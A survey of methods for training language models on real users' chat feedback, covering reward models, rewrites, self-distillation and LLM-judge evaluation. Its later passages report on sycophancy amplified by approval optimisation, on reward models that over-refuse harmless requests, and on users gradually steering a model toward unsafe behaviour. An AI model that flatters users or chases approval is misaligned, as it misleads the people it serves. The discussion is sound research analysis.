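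Because clear praise is rare, the researchers also accepted weaker signs of approval. If a neutral message closely resembled a positive one within two turns, they relabelled it as positive, because the answers around a praised answer are probably good too. This added 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive group by 29%, so the group must have grown to about 55,000, or three in ten of all the examples. With explicit praise and criticism alone, the share would have been about one in eighteen, so most of the positive labels evidently rest on weaker signs than explicit praise. The labelling instructions also allowed gpt-oss-120b to grade the answer itself when the user's message was unclear, so some labels may reflect the model's assessment rather than the user's.

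The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with the best of eight conventional reward models on each test. Some of the eight have 70 billion parameters.

| Test | WildReward | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% |
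| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward leads on two tests, and both reward factual accuracy. The hard part of RM-Bench also checks whether a reward model resists superficial cues such as length and style. The researchers suggest that users complain about long but wrong answers, so training on their reactions teaches a model not to favor such answers. Some of the lead may also come from Qwen3, the language model WildReward is built on, which is newer than those most of its rivals use. WildReward trails on human preferences, where one might have expected real users' reactions to help most.

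Reward models were consistently better when their training data came from more users. The researchers compared pairs of datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. A few heavy users probably repeat the same tastes and topics, so a company with millions of occasional users may have better data than one would expect from the size of its log.

The researchers corrected the labels on roughly 572 complaints about justified refusals, 0.3% of the data. They trained the 4-billion-parameter version with and without this correction. They also tested leaving out the extra positive examples.

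| Training data | Harmful requests: prefers the refusal | Harmless requests: prefers the helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without corrected refusals | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without extra positive examples | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the corrections, the reward model scored a harmful answer above a refusal in most cases. With them, it was wrong on 28% of harmless requests, up from 3% without them. A policy trained against this reward model could learn to refuse reasonable questions. Adding or removing the extra positive examples also moved the refusal scores by more than 10 points, although those examples were unrelated to safety. Users' reactions seem to contain too little evidence about refusals to determine which requests a model should refuse, so a developer would need to set that boundary with explicit labels.

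A WildReward score is meaningful on its own, which is a practical advantage over Bradley–Terry reward models, whose scores are meaningful only for comparing answers to the same prompt. A WildReward score of 1.5 predicts an unhappy user whatever the prompt. WildReward's comparisons are also more reliable when the two scores are further apart. When the researchers kept only the half of the RM-Bench comparisons with the largest score differences, accuracy rose to 87%. A developer could send the other half to human judges.

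A reward model can also score answers that no user has seen. WildReward was used this way to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts. Llama wrote eight answers to each prompt during training, and DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, chose the pairs. When Llama wrote all its answers before training began, the average reached only 58.6.

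### Writing the missing answer

Researchers can also build a preference pair by having a language model write the answer that the user should have received. Three groups have done this with WildChat conversations, and their methods differ mainly in which model writes the chosen answer.

Meta's RLHI (reinforcement learning from human interaction), which Jin and colleagues introduced in September 2025, has the model being trained rewrite its own answer using the user's follow-up message. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise what the user wanted, then gave the summary to the model that wrote the new answer. They made one version of their dataset with GPT-4 as the writer and another with the model being trained. In DRIFT, the model being trained writes a new answer after seeing the user's complaint, and the updated model does this again in each round of training.

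For each method, the table shows where the answers come from and one length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 result. The starting models differ, so the gains are not directly comparable.

| Method | Rejected answer | Chosen answer | Win rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHI | Model's own first answer | Its rewrite, if a reward model does not score it lower | 20.9% → 35.2% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| WildFeedback, GPT-4 version | Answer that drew the complaint | Written by GPT-4 from the summary | 22.9% → 34.2% (Llama 3 8B) |
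| WildFeedback, own-model version | Model's answer without the summary | Its answer with the summary, if GPT-4 finds it better | 22.9% → 30.1% (Llama 3 8B) |
| DRIFT | Answer that drew the complaint | New answer from the current policy | 39.7% → 42.7% (Qwen2.5 7B) |

All three methods then train the policy with DPO. A chosen answer can be wrong even when the user's complaint is clear, so the quality of the model that writes it matters. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers in 500 pairs against a checklist of the user's preferences. More than 70% of GPT-4's new answers fitted the preferences better than the rejected answers, compared with only about half of the smaller models' answers. The researchers removed pairs that failed this check from the version of the dataset in which each model wrote its own chosen answers.

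#### How much the users' feedback adds

Shi and colleagues compared WildFeedback, which has 20,281 examples, with pairs made from UltraFeedback's prompts. Those prompts come from existing instruction datasets, and GPT-4 chose the better answers without using any user reactions. WildFeedback gave better results in most comparisons, but often by small margins. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3 scored 34.2% with the GPT-4 version of WildFeedback and 32.2% with the GPT-4 version of UltraFeedback. Qwen 2 scored 39.4% with the same version of WildFeedback and 40.6% with that of UltraFeedback. With answers written by Qwen 2 itself, it scored 42.6% with WildFeedback and 38.3% with UltraFeedback.

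Jin and colleagues tested the effect of users' replies more directly by having the model write new answers from scratch, without seeing its first answer or the user's reply, and otherwise training it in the same way. This raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 20.9% to 34.7%, so the replies added only another half a point. The replies mattered more on a test with real WildChat requests, where OpenAI's o3 model judged how satisfied the particular user would be. The model won 32.5% of comparisons with ChatGPT's original answers before training, 46.3% after training on answers written from scratch, and 52.0% after training on rewrites that used the replies.

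RLHI filters its examples with a conventional reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and an automatic check for low quality. Much of its gain depends on these filters, as it gained about 20 points with them and about 3 without. The reward model was trained on explicit preference labels, so RLHI reduces the need for new labels but still relies on old ones.

Users' complaints may also not fit the answers used in training. The users in the log were talking to ChatGPT. To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages and had Llama write new versions of the chatbot's answers. If Llama had recommended an enzyme to the cook, the reply about keeping the beads whole would make little sense as criticism. A company that trains on its own chatbot's conversations would avoid this mismatch, at least while the log is recent.

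DRIFT's results also raise doubts about how much the complaints contribute. The models were first trained on the 491 natural pairs, then for two rounds on about 11,000 answers that had drawn complaints. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from WildChat, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 55.1 to 58.3. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model's raw win rate rose by 9 points, but by only 3 after correction for length, and training on the natural pairs had already provided 2.3 of those 3 points.

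Wang and colleagues then hid the complaint from the model while it wrote its new answers. The smaller model still scored 51.0 on WildBench, so reading the complaint made little difference. In another experiment, they replaced the answers that had drawn complaints with UltraFeedback answers that GPT-4 had rated poorly. The smaller model scored 50.3 and the larger one 59.3, about as good as with the original answers. DRIFT seems to work mainly because it moves the policy away from weak answers, and an LLM judge can find those as well as users can.

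The experiments show that old answers make bad examples to imitate. SPIN, a competing method, treated answers that users had liked as chosen and the policy's own new answers as rejected, and the smaller model's WildBench score fell from 48.7 to 37.9 in two rounds. Users in 2023 were pleased with answers that a 2025 model could easily improve on. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* reports a similar failure, in which training Qwen3-4B to imitate the chatbot answers in WildFeedback lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 37.9% to 18.9%. Complaints about old answers stay useful for longer than praise, because a better model should still avoid the same faults.

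### Predictions with and without the user's reply

The training method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (March 2026) uses the fact that a model can often correct itself after reading the user's reply. The researchers call it self-distillation because the model learns from a copy of itself that has read the reply. The method needs no label or second answer.

The model first calculates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the original answer from the conversation alone. It then does the same with the user's next message added to the prompt, along with an instruction to use that message as guidance. The difference between the logarithms shows how to change each token:

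Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

Here x is the conversation so far, o is the user's reply, yᵢ is the i-th token, and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the sequence of tokens before it. Training makes tokens with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. On average, this has the same effect as reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ordinary model and the copy that is given the reply.

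In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet," and the user objects that the answer was supposed to be YES or NO only.

Suppose the model originally gave YES a probability of 0.90, and gives it 0.95 after reading the objection. The difference is log(0.95/0.90), or about 0.05, so training barely changes this word. The comma is where the answer goes wrong, because the model should have stopped. If its probability falls from 0.60 to 0.03, the difference is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0, and training makes it much less likely. The next word, "water", follows a comma that the model has already written, so its probability may change less, say from 0.80 to 0.60, a difference of −0.29. (These probabilities are invented to show the calculation.)

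A "bad" label in KTO would have lowered the probability of the whole answer, including the correct YES, while self-distillation can keep the correct part. Irrelevant user replies have almost no effect on self-distillation. For example, if a user asks for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the second request gives the model no reason to change the email.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations containing about 50,000 replies. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and the hard prompts are the mathematics and coding part of Arena-Hard.

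| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

Qwen3-4B gained most on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard prompts, about an eighth of its score. The researchers suspect that smaller models use the reply less reliably. If a model cannot identify the error in its code, its second set of probabilities is no better than its first, and training on the difference adds noise. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on every test, though usually by only 1 to 3 points. The researchers also chose the learning rate using Qwen3-4B, which may have improved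 that model's best results.

They then trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations picked at random from WildChat, whether or not they contained feedback. Its AlpacaEval score rose to 50.7, a gain about half as large as the earlier one, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Self-distillation can therefore work on unfiltered logs, but it works better on conversations selected for feedback.

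The researchers also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's hidden reward. One assumption is that the model updates its view of its answer by Bayes' theorem. Taken literally, this would give the wrong result in the example. The objection is most likely to follow an answer that broke the rule, so seeing it should make such an answer more probable. The instruction to treat the reply as guidance presumably prevents this. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

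### What each method needs and whom it trusts

The methods differ in how much sorting they require and in how far they depend on the judgement of another model.

| Method | Data from the log | Where another model's judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Any answer with a good or bad label | Finding the feedback and labelling it |
| WildReward | About 186,000 graded reactions | Grading the reactions, and sometimes the answers |
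| RLHI | Follow-ups that ask for a change | Finding the follow-ups and filtering the rewrites |
| WildFeedback | About 20,000 examples of feedback | Finding and summarising it, and writing or checking answers |
| DRIFT | About 11,000 answers that drew complaints | Finding the complaints |
| Self-distillation | Any reply, about 50,000 in the experiments | None in training, but GPT-4 selected the better dataset |

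Self-distillation depends least on other models and is the easiest to apply to a new log. But it requires a policy that can already interpret feedback well, and it applies each reply only to the answer before it. WildReward takes more work to set up, but it can then score any number of new answers. KTO is the simplest choice when individual answers already have labels, such as thumbs ratings.

Nearly all of these results come from LLM judges, which may share the preferences of the models that graded the feedback or wrote the answers. One exception is a study by Jin and colleagues, in which ten people each compared answers at 50 points in real conversations. The participants preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama in 72.6% of cases.

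Unreasonable feedback is harder to handle. If a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house and calls the chatbot useless for refusing, the complaint becomes a "bad" label on a correct refusal under KTO. Training on that example makes refusals less likely, so the developer has to remove it first. WildReward includes a step to catch such cases, with the side effects described above.

When a model writes the missing answer, the outcome depends on that model. Shi and colleagues instructed the model to make the new answer safe, but admit that this is not foolproof. RLHI's reward model can reject a harmful rewrite if it has learned to recognise one. DRIFT has no such check, and the refusal would become the rejected answer. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that DRIFT barely changed how often standard attacks succeeded or how toxic the answers were, perhaps because the policy's safety training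 led it to refuse again.

Self-distillation cannot distinguish a fair complaint from a manipulative one. If a user's reply to a refusal makes helping more likely in the second set of probabilities, training will make that change permanent. The researchers warn that users could gradually steer a model towards unsafe behaviour this way. They suggest, but did not test, adding principles to the prompt that contains the reply, so that the model can evaluate the user's message against them.

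### Improving a model for everyone or for one person

Feedback can improve a model for all its users or adapt it to an individual user, and these goals sometimes conflict. Jin and colleagues used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. About 50% seemed to prefer full, informative answers and 36% concise ones, while the rest had no clear preference. A model trained on everyone's feedback will tend to give the full answers the larger group prefers, so users who prefer concise ones will keep complaining.

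RLHI deals with this by giving the model a persona, a short summary of each user's preferences based on earlier conversations. The persona p becomes part of the prompt, so the DPO loss stays the same except that each answer's implicit reward becomes:

r̂ = β log[π(y|x, p) / π₀(y|x, p)]

The model can then learn that one user prefers a short answer and another a long one, instead of averaging their preferences. Jin and colleagues also tried a variant that needs no follow-up message. The model generates 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the best and worst answers form a preference pair.

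The models were tested on held-out conversations from 100 users. The table shows how often o3 rated a model's answer as better suited to the user than ChatGPT's original answer, with and without the persona in the prompt.

| Training | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 38.2% | 39.8% |
| Rewrites from scratch | 52.5% | 54.6% |
| Rewrites using the follow-up | 54.6% | 62.5% |
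| Best of 64 answers, ordinary reward | 52.7% | 54.2% |
| Best of 64 answers, reward based on the persona | 61.0% | 62.3% |

Giving the untrained model a persona hardly helped, so the model needed training to use one. After training, information about the user added about 8 points, whether it came from follow-up messages or from the persona. This information improved the fit to each user but had almost no effect on general quality. On AlpacaEval, which has no particular user, choosing answers with the persona gave a win rate of 77.9%, compared with 77.0% for the ordinary reward. With the persona in the prompt, the model trained on rewrites was judged to follow instructions slightly less well, at 44.5% compared with 45.5%.

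As with WildReward, training on a wide range of users helped. Conversations from 1,268 people gave better results than the same amount of data from ten people, even though the test measured how well the model suited individuals. The model apparently needed data from more than ten people to learn the general skill of adapting to a user.

Self-distillation can adapt a model to one person by updating it after each reply. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked concise, casual answers suitable for beginners, and commented on summaries written by Qwen3-4B. After 50 replies, the updated model won more than 85% of comparisons with its original version, and after 200 it won more than 95%. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 replies, the model soon adapted to them. In another experiment, the model learned three compatible preferences one after another,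 including a dislike of emojis and of empty praise, without forgetting the earlier ones.

These simulated users were far more cooperative than real ones. The researchers instructed them to comment only on the preferences in their profile. A real user who wants help with a garnish is unlikely to send 50 clear messages about writing style. The researchers also used the same model to simulate the user and judge the results. Updating the model's weights for each person means storing a separate set of changes for everyone, whereas a persona works with a single shared model. *UPSHIFT* also adapts the model's behaviour using the user's past feedback without changing its weights, which makes a misread preference easier to undo.

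## Whether users' corrections tell a strong model anything new

For a developer with a log of complaints about an old chatbot, giving the same requests to a newer model and keeping its answers is easier than any of these training methods. If those answers are as good as ones written using the complaints, the complaints were useful only for finding requests that the old model handled badly. In the raspberry example, a better model might suggest an enzyme without the cook's help, but no model could tell from the original question that the beads were for a garnish.

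Liu, Zhang and Choi tested users' complaints in 2025 and found that they often added nothing. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend ran their own test and replied in September 2026 that the complaints help considerably, and that LLM judges fail to detect the benefit.

### Answering again, with and without the complaint

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges from WildChat and 1,000 from LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a user had criticised an answer. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, wrote two new answers to each request, one using the old answer and the complaint, and one using the request alone. A reward model then scored the answers twice, once with the complaint added to the request and once without it. The table shows how often the first answer named in each row scored higher.

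| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer against the old answer | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Answer using the complaint against the old answer | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Answer using the complaint against the fresh answer | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

The fresh answers easily beat the old ones, so a stronger model accounts for most of the improvement. Answers that used the complaint did badly against fresh ones when the reward model wasn't shown the complaint, because a method that keeps the beads whole may look oddly narrow to a reader who has seen only the cook's first question.

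The 48% is more surprising, because here the reward model had read the complaint and only one of the answers was written to address it. GPT-4o-mini also saw the old answer when it used the complaint, and may have copied some of that answer's weaknesses. Because the experiment added the complaint and the old answer together, it can't separate the value of the complaint from any harm done by the old answer.

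### Training on the new answers

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on GPT-4o-mini's answers, using 20,000 conversations for each version of the data. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 WildBench requests, which are more than five times as long on average. These are the scores for training on WildChat.

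| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

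On MT-Bench, Vicuna and Mistral both scored higher after training on answers that used the user's complaint than after training on fresh answers to the same requests. On WildBench, training on the answers that used the complaint led to lower scores, by about 5 points for Vicuna and 20 for Mistral. Training on LMSYS-Chat-1M gave a similar pattern, except that the complaints made no difference to Mistral's MT-Bench score.

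The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows such requests less closely. This fits the way they built the data. A model trained to answer the cook's original question with a method for keeping the beads whole learns to add a requirement that the question doesn't contain, which may help when a question is vague but gets in the way when it is precise.

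Complaints were not a reliable way to choose requests either. On WildBench, fresh answers to random requests worked at least as well as fresh answers to requests that had drawn complaints. On MT-Bench, choosing requests by complaints produced better data for Vicuna but worse data for Mistral.

KTO left Vicuna's MT-Bench score almost unchanged and lowered its WildBench score. It improved Mistral, but much less than training on GPT-4o-mini's answers did. This comparison puts KTO at a disadvantage, since KTO trained only on the old chatbot's answers and had no stronger model to imitate.

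### Errors planted on purpose

For their reply, Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted cases where they knew exactly what was wrong. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, many of them about programming, mathematics or logic. Gemini-3-Flash made four faulty copies of each answer, with a different kind of error in each:

- **Reversed cause.** High inflation made a central bank raise interest rates, but the faulty copy blames the inflation on the rates.
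- **Missing detail.** A database command for deleting inactive users loses the condition that limits it to inactive ones, so it deletes everybody.
- **Swapped name.** Instructions for working with a table of data name the wrong programming library.
- **Reversed logic.** An installation goes ahead only if the user is not an administrator, when it should require one.

Annotators checked 64 of the faulty answers and found that 92% were clearly wrong. Gemini-3-Flash also wrote a short, casual user message for every faulty answer, explaining how to fix the error. Gemini-3-Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each revised every faulty answer twice, once with the message and once without. Gemini-3.1-Pro checked whether the error was gone, and its verdicts agreed well with human annotators' verdicts (a kappa of 0.81).

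The message raised the share of errors that the large model fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the small model's share from 49.2% to 80.8%. (The paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% for the small model, but its results for the four kinds of error average to the higher figures.) Vaguer messages helped less. The small model fixed 59.5% of errors when the user said only that the answer was wrong, and 65.9% when the user said what was wrong without giving the solution.

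An accurate correction therefore helps even a strong model. But Gemini found most of the errors without the correction, which made a difference in only about one case in ten. Both revisions also started from the faulty answer, unlike the fresh answers in the earlier study. A strong model that had never seen the faulty answer would have little reason to recommend the wrong library, so answers written from scratch might have contained fewer of the planted errors than either revision. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't test any such answers.

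### What the judge preferred

Gemini-3.1-Pro also compared the two revisions of each answer, this time without seeing the user's message. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did the same with 1,000 pieces of criticism from real conversations. The last column covers only the cases in which the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not.

| Errors and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the feedback version, all cases | Judge chose it where only it fixed the problem |
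|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 27.2% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Planted, small | 49.2% | 80.8% | 51.2% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Real, large | 70% | 89% | 32.5% | 34.0% of 215 |
| Real, small | 26% | 53% | 35.0% | 54.0% of 274 |

In the last column, the judge should have chosen the feedback version nearly every time. For the large model's planted errors, it did so in little more than half of the cases. In the rest, it either called a tie or preferred an answer that was still wrong.

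Yet when the judge compared o3's original answers with the faulty copies, which differed only in these errors, it preferred the originals 97% to 99% of the time. It chose wrongly or called a tie in about 31 of 2,000 comparisons. Even if all of those were among the 205 cases in the table, the judge would have recognised the better answer in 85% of the 205. So most of the failures must have come from the other changes the models made while revising.

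A model given a complaint concentrates on the fault and is less likely to just polish the tone and layout. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made with feedback had proportionally more changes to content and fewer to style than revisions made without it. When they had the large model revise its answers twice, the judge preferred answers revised without any feedback to answers whose second revision used feedback, by 57.3% to 28.9%.

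They also suspect that models misjudge the errors they can't fix. Gemini-3-Flash judged the small model's revisions correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the feedback. The second group may simply be harder for anyone to judge. But other research also suggests that models share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' mistakes are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer, and both conditions apply to a Gemini judge comparing Gemini's answers.

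The judge's mistakes only partly explain this result. With planted errors, it chose the large model's feedback version 544 times and the other version 756 times, with 700 ties. If it had been right in all 205 cases where only the feedback version was correct, that version would still have trailed, 637 to 676. In most of the remaining cases both versions had fixed the error, and the judge may have had good reason to prefer the more polished one.

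### Why the real cases are less convincing

Nobody planted the errors in the real conversations, so the researchers needed another measure of success. They had the judge assess whether each revision did what the user's message requested. Only one version was written using that message, which gives it an advantage even if both answer the original question equally well. To limit this problem, the researchers kept only feedback that a model rated as useful to anyone asking the same thing. But if the cook's remark about the beads passed this filter, the judge would mark an excellent method for extracting bare seeds as a failure.

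Human annotators often disagreed with this measure. On 63 real revisions, their kappa with the judge was only 0.24. If the annotators and the judge had each called 80% of revisions successful, that kappa would mean they agreed on about 76% of them, compared with 68% expected by chance.

This weakens the 34% figure in particular. The judge chose the large model's feedback version in 32.5% of all real cases and in 34.0% of those where only that version had supposedly fixed the problem, so success by this measure made almost no difference to its choice. The judge may have missed the improvements, or many of the 215 cases may not have been improvements. Human judgements could have settled this, but the researchers found the answers too long and varied for people to compare reliably.

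The overall result depends on these cases. The judge preferred the feedback version in 325 of 1,000 real pairs and the other version in 554. If the feedback version had won all 215 disputed pairs, it would have led 467 to 419.

Real complaints are also less accurate than the messages about planted errors, which were true by design. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) looks at conversations in which an assistant disagreed with the user. Users pushed back 19.3% of the time when an LLM judge considered the assistant right, and 23.8% when it considered the assistant wrong. If the assistant were wrong in half of these disagreements, a user's objection would raise the probability that it was wrong from 50% to only 55%. When a different model labeled 150 of the cases, the rates were 14% and 27%, which would raise that probability to 66%.

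Wrong feedback can do more harm than accurate feedback does good. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a model revise answers to requests with several exact requirements. The first answers met 84% of the requirements. Telling the model to revise, with no other feedback, raised this to 87%, and giving it a perfect list of the failures raised it to 90%. Comments from an LLM judge that hadn't seen the requirements lowered it to 70%. Chatbot users know what they asked for, so their complaints should typically be better than the judge's comments. Even so, the instruction to revise produced about half the gain of perfect feedback.

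### How much feedback applies to other people

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter accepted 47.9% of the criticism it examined. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. They used a language model to split users' follow-up messages into separate points, then asked for each point whether every fully valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy it. A factual correction passes this test, but a request for an analogy about kitchens doesn't, because a valid answer could omit it.

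In messages from WildReward's dataset, about 19% of the points were needed by everyone. Another 43% were optional refinements, and 38% gave no reliable direction for improving the answer, often because they were vague or asked for something else. Without that last group, about 31% of the usable points were needed by everyone. One of the two estimates counts whole pieces of criticism and the other counts parts of messages, but it seems that between a third and a half of usable feedback should change how a model answers everybody.

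Li and colleagues also found that real logs contained fully usable feedback in 50.4% of tasks, compared with 97.0% for simulated users. They counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, correctly diagnosed a problem, and was specific enough to act on. An experiment with simulated complaints will therefore overstate what a developer can expect from a real log, even if its measurements are correct.

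*UPSHIFT* describes a method for using feedback that applies to only one person. The method records how each piece of feedback changes a model's internal activations, averages the changes over that user's conversations, and adds the average when the user asks something new. In a test with 40 simulated users, the best version raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, from 1364 to 1605. That difference corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. The judge knew each user's profile, so it could recognise an answer that suited the user.

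### Evidence from training

Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold in training, but they trained no models. The fairest test would be to train one copy of a model on corrected answers and another on fresh answers, then measure both without relying on a judge's taste. Liu and colleagues' experiments come closest, but GPT-4 scored the results. In Jin and colleagues' work on RLHI, users' replies improved scores much more on a test of how well answers satisfied the particular user than on a general benchmark.

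Li and colleagues trained Ministral3-14B, a recent open model, on 15,000 examples of real feedback. They used self-distillation to build corrections that every valid answer needed into the model's normal behaviour. They used optional refinements to train a second component, which either edits a finished answer or leaves it unchanged. On IFEval, which a program can score, self-distillation added 1.4 percentage points and the second component added another 2.4. On AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, they added 0.5 and 2.1. Scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

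These gains are modest, but judge bias can't explain the one on IFEval. The second component may help partly because it gives the model another chance to edit. When the researchers put both kinds of feedback into the model's normal behaviour, they lost most of the benefit of the optional refinements. This supports Liu and colleagues' suspicion that a model shouldn't learn one user's unstated wishes as a general rule.

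A correction also can't teach a model anything the user doesn't know. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small Qwen3 models every night on simulated work from the previous day. In an online shopping task where the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right, a separate model picked out clear verdicts from the user's reactions. For two weeks, four of five models trained on these verdicts stayed close in performance to models trained on the true outcomes. Models that judged their own work improved at first and then declined. But by day 60, the advantage of using the reactions had disappeared.

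In a customer-service task where the simulated customer couldn't see whether the assistant had done the job, 80% of the attempts selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Kongsilp's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly a strong model would improve or decline. But the customer still couldn't see whether a stronger model had done the job.

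Although their conclusions differ, both sides agree that an accurate correction helps a strong model repair a faulty answer, and that a judge that isn't shown the correction often prefers an answer that ignores it. It is unclear whether a corrected answer is better than a fresh one from the same strong model, and how much training on corrections helps people other than the user who complained. No direct response to Don-Yehiya and colleagues seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

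### Scoring models trained on feedback

LLM judges score most feedback-trained models by comparing two answers to a request, with no other information. Such a judge may miss much of the improvement if the training mainly corrected facts, and may overrate training that mainly made the answers more polished. The size of a gain on AlpacaEval is therefore weak evidence of whether a model learned anything from users' feedback, or whether it learned what users wanted.

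Giving a judge more information can help more than using a more expensive one. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on whether claims agreed with a source text. Without the source, the judges had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 59%, where guessing would give 50%. With the source, they reached 78% to 80%. Judges that cost 10 to 17 times as much didn't make up for leaving the source out. But extra material can also mislead a judge. When the judge checked news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the source cancelled most of the source's benefit, probably because a good summary can differ from the reference.

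A researcher could show the judge the user's complaint, as Liu and colleagues did, but the judge may then reward a response for following a mistaken complaint. Verifying the correction first and telling the judge what the error was would be safer. A program can often test answers in code and mathematics. When a request depends on personal taste, the person who made it is best placed to assess the answer.

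Using several judges solves only part of the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes as they improve. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), combining models from different families makes their errors less correlated but leaves some errors that they all share.

Researchers can also use a small set of reliable labels to estimate and correct an LLM judge's bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that, when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of reliable labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 verified judgements without an LLM judge still needs at least 500 with such a judge. A developer who trains a leading model on conversations to save money on labels must therefore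 still pay for many labels to find out whether the training worked.

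## What happens when models are optimised for user approval or engagement

The user reactions in an existing log usually come from conversations with a model that was not trained to elicit them. Once a developer uses those reactions as a reward, the model learns to write whatever earns them, which may have little to do with a good answer. Several companies have tried training on user reactions in live products and published the results.

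### How a small bias grows in training

Optimising a model for user approval can turn a slight preference among users into a much stronger tendency in the model. Suppose a chatbot can comment on a business plan in two equally accurate ways, one of which opens with praise. If 55% of users prefer the praise, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores that version about 0.2 higher. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model was equally likely to write either version, the trained model opens with praise 88% of the time when β is 0.1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.05.

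*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same idealised case, in which the reward model has unlimited data and the policy optimises the reward exactly. It traces sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, to the preferences themselves rather than to errors in modelling them. The paper proposes a correction to the reward, but the support for it is still theoretical. The argument also applies to paid comparisons, since annotators like agreement too.

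### Approval, continued use and considered interest

A thumbs-up records immediate approval, and another message or a visit the next day records continued use. Neither shows what the user would want after seeing the consequences and thinking them over.

Suppose a user who has quarrelled with his brother asks a chatbot what to text back. The chatbot takes his side and writes a cutting reply. He clicks the thumbs-up and returns every evening for the next message. A month later the brothers have stopped speaking and the user wishes the chatbot had suggested a phone call, but the company has recorded only positive signals. The signals can also make a helpful response look like a failure, since satisfied users often leave.

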